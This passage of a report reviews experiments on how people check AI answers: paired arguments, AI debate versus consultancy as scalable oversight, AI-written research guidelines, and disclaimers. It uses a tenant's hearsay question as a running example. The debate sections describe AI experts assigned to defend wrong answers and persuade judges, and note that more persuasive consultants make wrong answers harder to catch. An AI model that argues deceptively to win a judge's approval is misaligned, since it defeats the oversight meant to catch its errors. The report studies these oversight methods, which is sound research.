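Before chatting, half the participants read two arguments the model had written, one for each option. Earlier psychological research had found that considering the opposite view can reduce confirmation bias. The instructions explained that at least one argument had to contain a flaw and that both might, so finding a flaw in one did not prove the other option right.

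Participants who read the arguments were right 73% of the time after the chat, and those who did not were right 69% of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved (p = 0.43), so these results do not show that reading the arguments helped. The 69% is significantly below the model's 75% (p = 0.003) and the 73% is not (p = 0.37), but those tests compare each group with the model, not with the other group.

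Reading arguments for both sides made people less willing to follow the model. Their confidence in its answer rose by 1.07 on the log-odds scale, compared with 1.60 in the other group. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often (p < 0.001), and the researchers found no matching loss in accuracy when the model was right. However, they had not planned this comparison, and their planned test of whether the arguments helped people respond differently to right and wrong answers found no effect (p = 0.48). The result is promising but needs to be replicated.

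Reading both arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate. Their Brier score, which penalises confident errors most heavily, was 0.376, against 0.329 for the other group (lower is better). Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the model's accuracy, since the other group trusted the model more and it was usually right.

An opposing argument could help the tenant because her AI's answer left something out. An AI told to argue that the remark is admissible would probably mention the warning to the landlord, which would give her the word "notice" to search for. But an AI can also produce a plausible argument against a correct answer. If she had no photographs and needed the remark to prove the rot itself, the AI would be right to call the remark hearsay, and she might doubt that answer after reading an argument about the warning.

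### Two experts arguing before a judge

Reading one argument for each side is a short form of debate, a method of scalable oversight that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides who is right. The method depends on lies being harder to tell convincingly than to refute.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported an early success. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Two debaters who had read the story each defended one of two answers, and they could reveal short quotations that the software marked as genuine. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single expert, who was assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time.

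The experts in the main test were people, mostly from New York University's debate team, and debate raised the judges' accuracy from 74% under consultancy to 84%. In about half of the errors under consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest expert. In a debate, the opponent could supply that evidence. Debate made no difference when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

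*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with stronger AI debaters and found that debate had an advantage.

| Experts | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% |
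| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI models | 76% | 54% |

In the same experiment, some of the human judges could question the debaters and others only read a finished transcript, but both groups were equally accurate. This surprised the researchers, who had thought questions would let judges direct the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Making the consultants more persuasive had improved their arguments for wrong answers more than their arguments for right ones. If the same holds for people, a chatbot that gets better at explaining itself could become harder to check by talking to it.

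Both experiments gave the experts a text that the judge could not see and a way to prove that a quotation was real. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. The tenant, by contrast, can read Rule 801(c) herself but does not know how to apply it. Debate works less well in that situation, at least with AI judges. Kenton and colleagues tested it in 2024 on tasks where the debaters had no private information. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports in a summary of that work that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

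### A consultant that is wrong half the time

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. In a standard consultancy, the AI is assigned the wrong answer half the time, whereas a legal chatbot gives the answer it prefers, which is usually right. Fabien Roger named this second set-up open consultancy in 2024. In his version, developers also train the AI to convince the person judging it. Recchia and colleagues, like Kenton and colleagues before them, used a version without that training.

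An experiment can make an oversight method look good by comparing it with a weak alternative. If the consultant is wrong half the time, a judge who always defers scores only 50%. Participants in the preliminary experiment accepted about 82% of right answers and caught 37.5% of wrong ones, so they would score about 60% with that consultant and beat the judge who defers. With a consultant who is right more than about two-thirds of the time, the same behaviour would score worse than deferring.

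| | Model wrong on a quarter of the questions | Model wrong on half of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 71% | 60% |
| Accuracy of always deferring | 75% | 50% |
| **Difference** | **−4 points** | **+10 points** |

In the right-hand column, participants seem to oversee the model successfully, although they do nothing differently. In practice, they would probably trust the model less if they knew it was wrong half the time, so the column shows only how the arithmetic changes.

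The ten-point advantage of debate over consultancy needs the same caution. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges caught dishonest human consultants 60% of the time, so they must have believed honest ones about 88% of the time to average 74%. If those rates held with a consultant that was right 95% of the time, the judges would score about 87%, which is above the 84% they reached with debate but below the 95% they would get by always deferring to the consultant.

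Judges can also tell more easily when an assigned consultant is wrong, because it may have to defend an answer that it has good evidence against. GPT-4 defended such answers so badly that judges noticed. In open consultancy, the AI defends a wrong answer only when it has chosen that answer, and its argument may be as fluent and well organised as its arguments for right answers, as in the faulty hearsay reply.

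The researchers had good reasons to assign sides. Michael and colleagues wanted to imitate a worst case, in which training on human approval has taught an AI to sound truthful whether or not it is. Assigning sides evenly also gives an experiment as many wrong answers to study as right ones, whereas Recchia and colleagues had only one wrong answer per person. But for someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot that is usually right, the relevant comparison is with open consultancy.

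Recchia and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which the AI defends its preferred answer against an opponent. With weak AI models as judges, debate had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy. It made judges more accurate when the AI was wrong but less accurate when it was right. In the preliminary experiment, paired arguments produced a similar gain for human judges when the AI was wrong, with no detectable loss when it was right.

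### Human judges since 2025

More recent experiments have tested whether debate can correct people who start with a false belief. The story experiments avoided this problem because nobody had opinions about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19 and judges with differing prior beliefs. With debate, the human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

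Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each person judged one case, and the experts were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger model than those in the earlier experiments. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Questioning a consultant left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.25% before and 48.75% after, but people became more confident.

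The conversation made people more confident without making them more accurate, which is a warning for anyone who checks an AI by questioning it. The result is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. Judges who had read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Going by the percentages, about 90 people took part in the debate condition and 80 in the consultancy, so chance could easily explain the nine-point gap between their final scores. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts verified them.

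The consultant in this experiment also had to defend an assigned answer, so the comparison with open consultancy is still unsettled. Recchia and colleagues said they knew of no published test in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. None of the debate experiments described here used legal questions. The preliminary experiment, which used paired arguments, comes closest, but its main results combine contract and evidence law with medicine and Lojban, so they don't show whether arguments for both sides help more or less on legal questions.

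## Using research questions written by the AI to check its legal answers

If a tenant only questions the AI, everything she learns about the law comes from its answers. She could search the web instead, but the faulty hearsay answer gives her no reason to search for "notice". The AI might be able to give her that lead, because a model that reaches a wrong conclusion may still be able to list the points the conclusion depends on. She could then look those up in sources the AI did not write. Recchia and colleagues tested this kind of AI-directed research in their main experiment.

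### Sixteen hours of checking

The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK through Upwork. All of them had completed a short version of the task, and the team had judged them prompt and committed. Each person answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks, 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. The law questions came from the same bar-exam book as in the preliminary experiment. The team added irrelevant details and changed the wording so that nobody could find an answer by pasting the question into a search engine. Experts then confirmed that every question still had a clear right answer.

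The AI was gpt-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from 2023. It reasoned step by step and then chose an option. The researchers selected questions so that the AI was right on nine of the 12 in each subject. Each participant therefore saw 12 wrong answers, six of them about law, whereas participants in the preliminary experiment had seen only one. Participants read in the instructions that the AI was correct most, but not all, of the time.

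For each question, participants went through four steps.

1. They read the question and used a slider to state how probable each option was.
2. They read the AI's reasoning and answer, and moved the slider again.
3. They searched online for about 20 minutes without using generative AI, and recorded their screens.
4. They moved the slider a last time.

A random half of the participants also saw six research guidelines below the AI's answer. Their instructions were to take the guidelines seriously and follow any that seemed useful. The other half saw only the answer, which made their condition an open consultancy. The experiment was large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting a gain of about eight percentage points, or four more right answers out of 48.

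The experiment ran in two waves, with 67 people completing the first and 39 the second. Everyone earned $17.50 per question. After the first wave, the researchers decided that the instructions and incentives were deficient, so they paid people in the second wave another $15 for each right answer. They also started the 20-minute timer after people had finished reading the question, the AI's answer and any guidelines, whereas in the first wave it had run while they read.

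### How the AI wrote the guidelines

To produce the guidelines, Recchia and colleagues gave the same model the question and its own answer, but described the answer as the claims of "an AI assistant". They warned the model that the claims might be false and that the assistant might have overlooked key information. They then asked for exactly six questions whose answers would help a person choose between the two options. A person had to be able to answer each question by searching the internet, and the list had to cover anything important that the assistant had left out. The model also had to note how urgent each question was and why, for example because it was "especially unsure" about a point.

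One of the Lojban problems was to translate "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The AI chose the sentence with *klaku* over the one with *krixa*, because it took *krixa* to mean "scream". Its first two guidelines, both marked high priority, were to look up the exact translation of each word. Anyone with an online Lojban dictionary could do that in a few minutes.

Legal answers seldom depend on a single dictionary entry. Given the faulty hearsay answer, a model might respond to the same prompt with a list like this invented one:

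- How does Rule 801(c) define hearsay? (high priority)
- Does a spoken remark count as a "statement" under Rule 801? (high priority)
- Does the neighbour's move abroad make him unavailable as a witness? (high priority)
- Does any exception to the hearsay rule cover remarks about the condition of a building? (medium priority)
- Can a party offer an out-of-court statement for some purpose other than proving that it is true? (medium priority)
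- Does the tenant's state follow the federal definition? (low priority)

Only the question about other purposes would lead the tenant to discover the AI's mistake. The questions about the definition lead to accurate pages that seem to support the AI's answer. The question about the neighbour's absence leads to Rule 804, which admits certain statements by people who cannot testify, but she would find that none of its exceptions fits the neighbour's remark. If she worked down the list from the top, she could spend 20 minutes reading real law and become more certain that the remark was useless to her.

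### Accuracy and confidence after the research

The guidelines did not make people more accurate.

| | With guidelines | Without guidelines | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Final accuracy, everyone** | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| First wave | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Second wave | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |
| **Gain in log odds on the right answer, everyone** | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.09 |
| First wave | 0.92 | 1.19 | 0.018 |
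| Second wave | 1.15 | 1.13 | 0.87 |

A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published means and spreads, runs from about three points worse with the guidelines to one point better. That makes the eight-point gain the researchers were looking for very unlikely, at least with these questions and this model. Participants each did up to 16 hours of research, but both groups averaged a point or two below the 75% they would have scored by copying the AI's answers.

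In the first wave, people with guidelines did worse on every measure. The researchers had not planned to analyse the waves separately, and the same rough method suggests that chance could account for the difference between the waves. A planned secondary analysis of the whole sample also found that people with guidelines improved less (p = 0.010). That analysis allowed people to differ in where they started but not in how much they improved, so it may overstate the certainty. The simpler test, with one number per person, gave p = 0.09. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that guidelines failed to help much, but only weak evidence that they did harm.

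Participants knew very little about these subjects, so they could not have gained much from the know-or-defer rule. Before they saw the AI's answer, their average log odds on the right option were about 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of 54%. By the end, the log odds had risen by 1.17 in the group without guidelines. About a third of that rise came when this group read the AI's answer, and the rest came during their research.

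The average could have risen even if the research didn't help people judge the answers. The AI was right three times in four, so becoming surer of everything it told them would also have raised the average. Recchia and colleagues found that in both groups, confidence in the AI's answer kept rising during the research even when the answer was wrong.

It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones (p < 0.001), so people did respond to some sign of whether the AI was right. In the group without guidelines, the gap was 0.72 on the log-odds scale. The size of the steps follows from a little algebra. Let *w* be the average step towards a wrong answer, so that the average step towards a right one is *w* + 0.72. Since a step towards a wrong answer is a step away from the right one, the average gain on the right answer is

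0.75 × (*w* + 0.72) − 0.25 × *w* = 1.17,

which makes *w* about 1.26. With guidelines, the gap was about 0.50 and the gain 1.00, and *w* comes out at 1.25.

| Average step towards the AI's answer, from first slider to last | With guidelines | Without guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 1.75 (multiplies the odds by 5.8) | 1.98 (by 7.2) |
| The AI was wrong | 1.25 (by 3.5) | 1.26 (by 3.5) |

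The guidelines made people more hesitant about right answers but not about wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they ended with the right answer.

A person who has no view of her own and knows only that the AI was right 75% of the time should multiply the odds on its answer by 3. After checking a wrong answer, participants had multiplied the odds on it by 3.5 on average. They did not know the exact 75% figure, and the average combines people who caught the error with people who became almost certain the answer was right. Even so, the research did not lower average confidence in wrong answers below what the AI's record alone would have justified.

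This rise in confidence in wrong answers suggests that people counted something as support when it wasn't. Bad luck in searching does not easily explain it. Someone who weighs evidence correctly will sometimes find a misleading page and grow surer of a wrong answer, but averaged over many wrong answers, her research should lower her confidence in them, or leave it unchanged if the searches reveal nothing. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, and suggest that participants grew more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims.

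That reading is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the bias. Everyone in the two randomised groups saw the AI's answer before searching, so neither group shows how they would have searched without it. No group took a 20-minute break without research and then set the slider again, so some of the rise might have come from rereading the AI's explanation. With only 12 wrong answers, a few on which the web itself is misleading could have affected the average.

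### What participants took as confirmation

Participants also wrote short summaries of their reasoning. A common theme was that they grew more confident in the AI's answer when they found nothing that specifically contradicted it. The remarks that Recchia and colleagues published come from cases where the AI was wrong and the person became more confident that it was right. The researchers chose these remarks as particularly clear examples, so they do not show how common this reasoning was.

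One participant relied heavily on the AI's suggestions when researching an evidence question and concluded that the evidence was admissible under several exceptions to the hearsay rule. The correct answer was option B, but the participant wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." The exceptions exist, and the participant had presumably read about them. The participant misapplied them to the facts, and the AI makes the same kind of mistake in the tenant's case.

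Another participant found a legal question hard to understand and did not feel that the research had come close to an answer. This person saw no choice but to lean towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". Deferring to the AI may have been the best available policy, but the participant already knew before searching that the AI was usually right. The participant's confidence still rose, although the search gave no reason for that if it revealed nothing.

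A third participant, researching a medical condition, found no information that "specifically disputed" the AI's answer and called it 100% certain. A fourth researched each guideline in turn, reasoning that a mismatch with the AI's answer could expose an error, and found that they all matched. This is sensible if one of the guidelines covers the point on which the answer is wrong and the person understands what she finds. Otherwise, the findings will match whether the answer is right or wrong.

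Like a chat that reveals no contradiction, a search that finds no problems is reassuring only if such searches often expose wrong answers. If an AI is right 75% of the time, and a person's research exposes one in five of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one, finding nothing raises the probability that an answer is right only to 79%. To raise it to 90%, the research would have to expose two-thirds of the wrong answers. Participants couldn't estimate what share of errors their research exposed, because nobody told them which errors they had missed.

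### Weak guidelines and other explanations

The simplest explanation for the lack of benefit is that many of the guidelines were poor. For each of the 12 wrong answers, the researchers asked an expert in the subject which of the six guidelines were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer. The experts, who did not see the AI's priority labels, judged 39% of the guidelines useful. The ratings for the six wrong legal answers were as follows.

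| Wrong answer | Useful guidelines | Useful guidelines among those the AI marked high priority |
|---|---|---|
| Contract law, question A | 3 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Contract law, question B | 1 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| Contract law, question C | 2 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Evidence law, question A | 1 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Evidence law, question B | 3 of 6 | 2 of 3 |
| Evidence law, question C | 4 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| **Total** | **14 of 36 (39%)** | **10 of 18 (56%)** |

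The rates for the other subjects were ten out of 18 for surgery and four out of 18 for Lojban. However, every wrong answer came with at least one useful guideline, so the model could often point towards an issue that it had just got wrong. Its priority labels also helped. In law, experts judged ten of the 18 high-priority guidelines useful, against four of the other 18, so a person with limited time would have done better to research only the high-priority ones.

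But she would still have had to recognise which guideline mattered, research it and understand what she found. Recchia and colleagues note that many of the questions would have taken substantial time to answer properly. Checking six guidelines in 20 minutes leaves little more than three minutes for each. That is about enough time to find the text of Rule 804, but probably not to work out whether it applies.

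The experts rated guidelines only for wrong answers, so nobody knows how the guidelines for the 36 right answers compared. The prompt may have caused problems for the right answers, because it required the model to give six reasons to investigate every answer and say which mattered most. A person who read that the AI was "especially unsure" about a point could not treat this as a sign of error without knowing how often the AI expressed the same doubt about right answers. This could explain why people with guidelines moved less towards right answers.

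If poor guidelines were the main problem, people should have caught more errors on the questions with three or four useful guidelines than on those with one. Neither version of the paper reports this comparison. Recchia and colleagues link to their code and data, but 12 wrong answers would allow only a weak test.

The researchers also suggest that the guidelines imposed a mental load, because people had to divide their attention between their own reasoning and a list of someone else's questions. Some may have worked through the list mechanically. The researchers cite a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that automation bias gets worse under cognitive load. The timing of the shortfall fits this explanation, since people with guidelines fell behind during the research and not when they first read the AI's answer. However, the experiment did not measure mental load, and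 the timing would also fit if people had spent their time on unhelpful questions.

In the first wave, the timer ran while people read, so those with six guidelines to read had less time left to search, which may explain their disadvantage. In the second wave, the timer started after the reading, and the disadvantage disappeared. But the bonus for right answers and the wording of the instructions also changed, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered, if any did.

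People may also have lacked the time or knowledge to check the answers. Those in the second wave could search for longer than 20 minutes and would earn $15 for a correct answer, but few kept searching. Those who stopped may have already felt sure or not known what to try next, and more time would not have helped much in either case. Professional experience in law made no significant difference to the results, but the analysis covered all four subjects together and only ten people in the study reported such experience, so we can't infer much about how well a lawyer would have checked the legal answers.

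The researchers also tried automating the checking. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered the question and broke the problem and its answer into factual statements. A program then searched Google for evidence on each statement, and Claude used the results to decide which option was right. This method was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly. In the hearsay case, such a program would find support for nearly every statement in the faulty answer.

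### From exam questions to a legal problem

Recchia and colleagues do not report accuracy for law alone. Half of the questions were legal, but every overall result also includes surgery and Lojban. The guidelines could have helped slightly in law and hurt in Lojban, where the experts liked them least, and the overall results would not show this difference. Even a separate figure for law would be based on only 24 questions and six AI errors, too few to generalise to contract and evidence law, let alone to housing or immigration.

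The two-option format probably made checking easier than it is in real life. Participants could see the alternative answer, so if the AI chose A, they could search for reasons to prefer B. The tenant sees a single answer and has to imagine what a better one might be. In an equivalent experiment, she would see both "the remark is hearsay" and "the remark is not hearsay if you offer it to show that the landlord had a warning", and the second option contains the word she needs. On the other hand, the researchers had disguised their questions to defeat simple searches, whereas someone with a common problem can often find a guide from a court or charity that addresses it directly.

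A current model could change the result in either direction. It would probably write better guidelines and make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes might be harder for a layperson to find, and she would need a stronger reason to overrule a more accurate AI. Unlike people with legal problems, the participants were paid and had no personal connection to the question, and at least one delegated the task to someone else, which the rules allowed. A tenant who stands to lose her case might search harder, but she might also prefer whichever answer helps her win.

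The experiment tested one way of writing guidelines, with one model. In the abstract of the 2026 version, Recchia and colleagues write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". Guidelines written by a lawyer, or ranked more carefully by a better model, might have produced a different result.

### The people who searched without AI

Ten other freelancers answered the questions by searching the web without seeing the AI's answers or guidelines. They averaged 73%, about the same as the groups who had the AI's help.

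| | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 10 | 73% | 12 points |
| AI answer and search | about 53 | 74% | 4 points |
| AI answer, guidelines and search | about 53 | 73% | 6 points |

The average for search alone comes from only ten people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 82%. Search alone could therefore be considerably better or worse than search with the AI. The researchers added this group outside the randomised trial and describe its results as exploratory.

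The standard deviation of 12 points is about six questions out of 48, compared with two or three in the groups that saw the AI's answers. If everyone had copied the AI, they would all have scored 36 out of 48, with no spread. The narrow spread in those groups therefore suggests that the AI moved people's answers closer to its own, which helped those who would have done badly and may have held back those who would have done well.

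Two of the ten scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. Two others scored 58.3% and 50%, lower than 98% of those 106. The person with the highest score made five mistakes in 48 answers, so they must have correctly answered at least seven of the 12 questions that the AI got wrong. A person without the AI's help could therefore find enough information on the web to correct most of the AI's errors.

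If ability alone decided the scores and the ten were a random sample, there would be a less than 1% chance that the two best of all 116 people were both in that group. This hints that the AI's answers kept strong researchers in the main groups from doing as well. But the ten were not a random sample, and nobody would have thought to make this comparison without first seeing the scores. The two may have been unusually good at this, and might have done just as well with the AI's answer in front of them. Testing that would require randomly assigning a much larger group to search without AI.

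Recchia and colleagues tried to teach a newer model, GPT-4o, the methods of the two people who did best. They trained it on 72 of the pair's recorded research sessions to imitate how the two searched and read. The model then generated imaginary sessions for 362 new questions, but its answers after these sessions were no more accurate than when the researchers asked it directly. This is only weak evidence about the value of the pair's methods, because the model did not search the web and could only invent what it might have found.

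### What independent research could add

A person who searches alone is no more accurate than this AI, but her conclusion can still be useful if she reaches it independently. Suppose that she is right 73% of the time and the AI 75% of the time, and that whether one is wrong has no bearing on whether the other is. On a two-option question they are both right with probability 0.73 × 0.75 = 0.5475 and both wrong with probability 0.27 × 0.25 = 0.0675. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that an agreed answer is right is

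0.5475 / (0.5475 + 0.0675) = 89%.

The AI and the person would disagree on 38.5% of the questions. On those, the AI would be right 53% of the time and the person 47%, so neither's answer could settle the disagreement. If she always deferred to the AI, the final accuracy would still be 75%, but she would know which answers to doubt. The disagreements would include 73% of the AI's errors, and if she took every disagreement to a lawyer who resolved it correctly, overall accuracy would reach 93%.

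In practice, the AI's errors and the person's are probably not independent. The AI learned from many of the same kinds of pages the person reads, so a common misstatement of the law can mislead both. Some questions are also harder for everybody. Examiners write wrong options for bar-exam questions to tempt candidates who miss a distinction, and a model that misses the same distinction will choose the same option. The table shows what happens if the person is right 73% of the time overall but shares more of the AI's errors.

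| Person's accuracy when the AI is right | Person's accuracy when the AI is wrong | How often they agree | How often an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 62% | 89% |
| 81% | 50% | 73% | 83% |
| 87% | 30% | 83% | 79% |

As the person's errors come to resemble the AI's, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. In the bottom row, agreement raises the probability that an answer is right only four points above the AI's 75%, although the person may find it very reassuring to agree with the AI on five questions out of six.

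The person's errors become even more closely linked to the AI's if she reads its answer before she searches, and the guidelines can strengthen that link because the AI also chooses what she investigates. If the AI overlooks the tenant's purpose in offering the remark, both its answer and its questions may omit that purpose. This does not always happen, since experts rated at least one guideline useful for every wrong answer. But in the experiment, people read those guidelines directly below a confident argument for the wrong conclusion.

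The tenant could form a more independent judgment by doing her research and writing down her conclusion before she reads the AI's answer. Participants in the main experiment recorded a probability before they saw the AI's answer, but they had not yet done any research, so that first judgment was usually little better than a guess. If the tenant searched first, though, she would have the same problem as before: she does not know to look for "notice". She could try to solve this by asking the AI which questions decide whether a neighbour's remark is admissible, and telling it not to answer them. The experiment did not test this approach, because everyone who received the guidelines saw them together with the AI's answer.

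## Warnings, explanations and evidence as aids to checking

The research guidelines that Recchia and colleagues placed beside the AI's answers did not make people more accurate. Other researchers have added warnings, coloured the words for which a model's uncertainty was high, hidden the model's conclusion, attached links, or shown the evidence without the verdict. Any of these changes may only make people more or less willing to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. A change improves checking only if it widens the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

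### A disclaimer, coloured words and a missing conclusion

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three such changes in a preregistered experiment with 400 people from Prolific. Each person answered two multiple-choice questions adapted from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the entrance exam for American law schools, and estimated the number of beans in two photographed jars. They answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers designed the advice on the LSAT questions to be wrong half the time.

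A control group saw a recommended answer with a short explanation. A second group saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it, because the model might lack information about the user's situation. For a third group, the researchers coloured the words to which the model had assigned a low probability when generating them. The fourth group had to work out the recommendation themselves, either from an argument that supported one option without naming it or from an estimate of the number of beans that left out the final sum.

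Bo and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the advice contradicted a person's first answer, because someone who already agrees has no decision to make. They measured how often people switched to the advice when it was right (*r* in the earlier sections) and how often they rejected it when it was wrong (*c*). A low *r* means underreliance and a low *c* means overreliance. They also calculated *r* / (1 − *c*), the ratio from Goldman's argument about followers, which rises above 1 as people get better at telling right advice from wrong.

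The first three rows of the table give their results for the LSAT questions. The last two apply those rates to 100 disagreements, counting a decision as good if the person follows right advice or rejects wrong advice.

| | Control | Disclaimer | Coloured words | Unnamed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice (*r*) | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Rejected wrong advice (*c*) | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
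| *r* / (1 − *c*) | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Good decisions if the advice is right 50% of the time | 55.0 | 63.5 | 57.0 | 60.5 |
| Good decisions if the advice is right 90% of the time | 63.8 | 69.5 | 53.0 | 58.5 |

Colouring the words and leaving the answer unnamed both significantly reduced overreliance (p = 0.01 and p = 0.002). People in those groups also followed correct advice less often, though neither drop was significant on its own. When half the advice was wrong, their caution did little harm. If only a tenth were wrong and they behaved the same way, the group with coloured words would make about 11 fewer good decisions per 100 than the control group. Someone who always took the advice would make 90 good decisions per 100.

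Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04), and the evidence for that is weak. The researchers made nine comparisons with the control group on the LSAT questions without correcting for multiple comparisons, and everyone answered the same two questions. None of the changes improved the ratio on the bean-counting task. The disclaimer may have made people reread the explanation more critically, but it can't have worked by getting them to verify the advice elsewhere, because the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people who see the same disclaimer under every answer may learn to ignore it.

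The coloured words are also a weak aid to checking because they show the model's uncertainty about which word to write next, not about whether a claim is true. They could not mark the mistake in the faulty hearsay answer, because that mistake was a missing sentence.

### What an LSAT question tests

An LSAT logical-reasoning question presents a short passage and asks, for example, what follows from it or what it assumes. The tenant's problem could be turned into one like this:

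*A statement made outside a trial is hearsay only if a party offers it to prove that what it asserts is true. A tenant offers her neighbour's remark about a rotten step only to prove that her landlord had received a warning. Which of the following must be true?*

The right option would be that the remark is not hearsay. A careful reader could choose it without knowing anything about hearsay beforehand, because the passage supplies the rule and the one fact that matters. The real tenant has to find the rule, check that no later decision has changed it, and realise that her purpose in offering the remark matters. Bo and colleagues chose LSAT questions because ordinary people can reason about them, and avoided questions that require prior factual knowledge.

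The skill is still part of applying law. Someone good at LSAT questions might notice that the faulty hearsay answer never establishes what the tenant is offering the remark to prove, which the rule requires. She would then know the argument has a gap, but might not know enough about negligence to fill it. LSAT trials therefore help show whether people can spot a conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises in front of them, but they are much less informative about whether people can tell that a rule or relevant fact is missing.

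### How people judge their own assisted scores

A person is unlikely to notice such a gap if she already believes that she and the AI have got the answer right. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to answer 20 LSAT questions with ChatGPT and then estimate how many they had got right. Their paper, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, has since appeared as *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser*. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message per question. They averaged about 13 right answers, three more than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, but they overestimated their scores by four.

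People who knew more about how AI works were more confident and less accurate in judging their own performance. The same pattern appeared in a second study, with 452 people, that included a group without AI and offered payment for accurate self-estimates. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, though they could have asked for a counterargument or looked for contradictions.

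When people work without AI, weak performers typically overestimate their scores more than strong ones do, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues found that this pattern disappeared when people used AI, so strong reasoners could not assume that their own estimates were accurate.

People don't always overestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-item final test, and the average prediction was slightly too low in every group, including those who had used AI. Whether people overestimate themselves may depend on the task and on what they have to predict. In the same study, giving people feedback on their own thinking, rewarding effort, or doing both made no significant difference to the accuracy of their predictions (p = 0.219).

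### Following wrong answers that are easy to check

Overconfidence would do less harm if people checked an AI's answer whenever checking was easy. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people do this, using problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the test's best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The answer that first comes to mind is ten cents, but the right answer is five. Anyone who can add can rule out ten cents in seconds, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

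In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such problems alone, while 238 could also consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale. People who had the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

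They therefore overturned 20.2% of the wrong answers and 7.3% of the right ones, which made them 2.8 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. Even if they had replaced every wrong answer they overturned with a right one, overruling the AI would have improved their accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 73% of the time. Their acceptance of an answer was also almost no evidence that it was right, since it should multiply an observer's odds that the answer was right by only 1.16 (0.927/0.798).

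The 79.8% figure overstates how much the chatbot misled people, because many would have given the same wrong answers without it. Comparing accuracy avoids this problem.

| | Share of problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The last two rows include problems on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot affected only those who consulted it, a wrong answer cut their accuracy by about 27 percentage points (14.3/0.528). Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than those who got fewer.

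Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The term is close to what this report calls deference, but the experiment measured which answers people gave, not how they reached them. Some may have thought about the rationale and found it convincing. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers, while those with greater trust in AI were more likely to, which suggests that scrutiny varied between people. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system with a better record can be the best policy.

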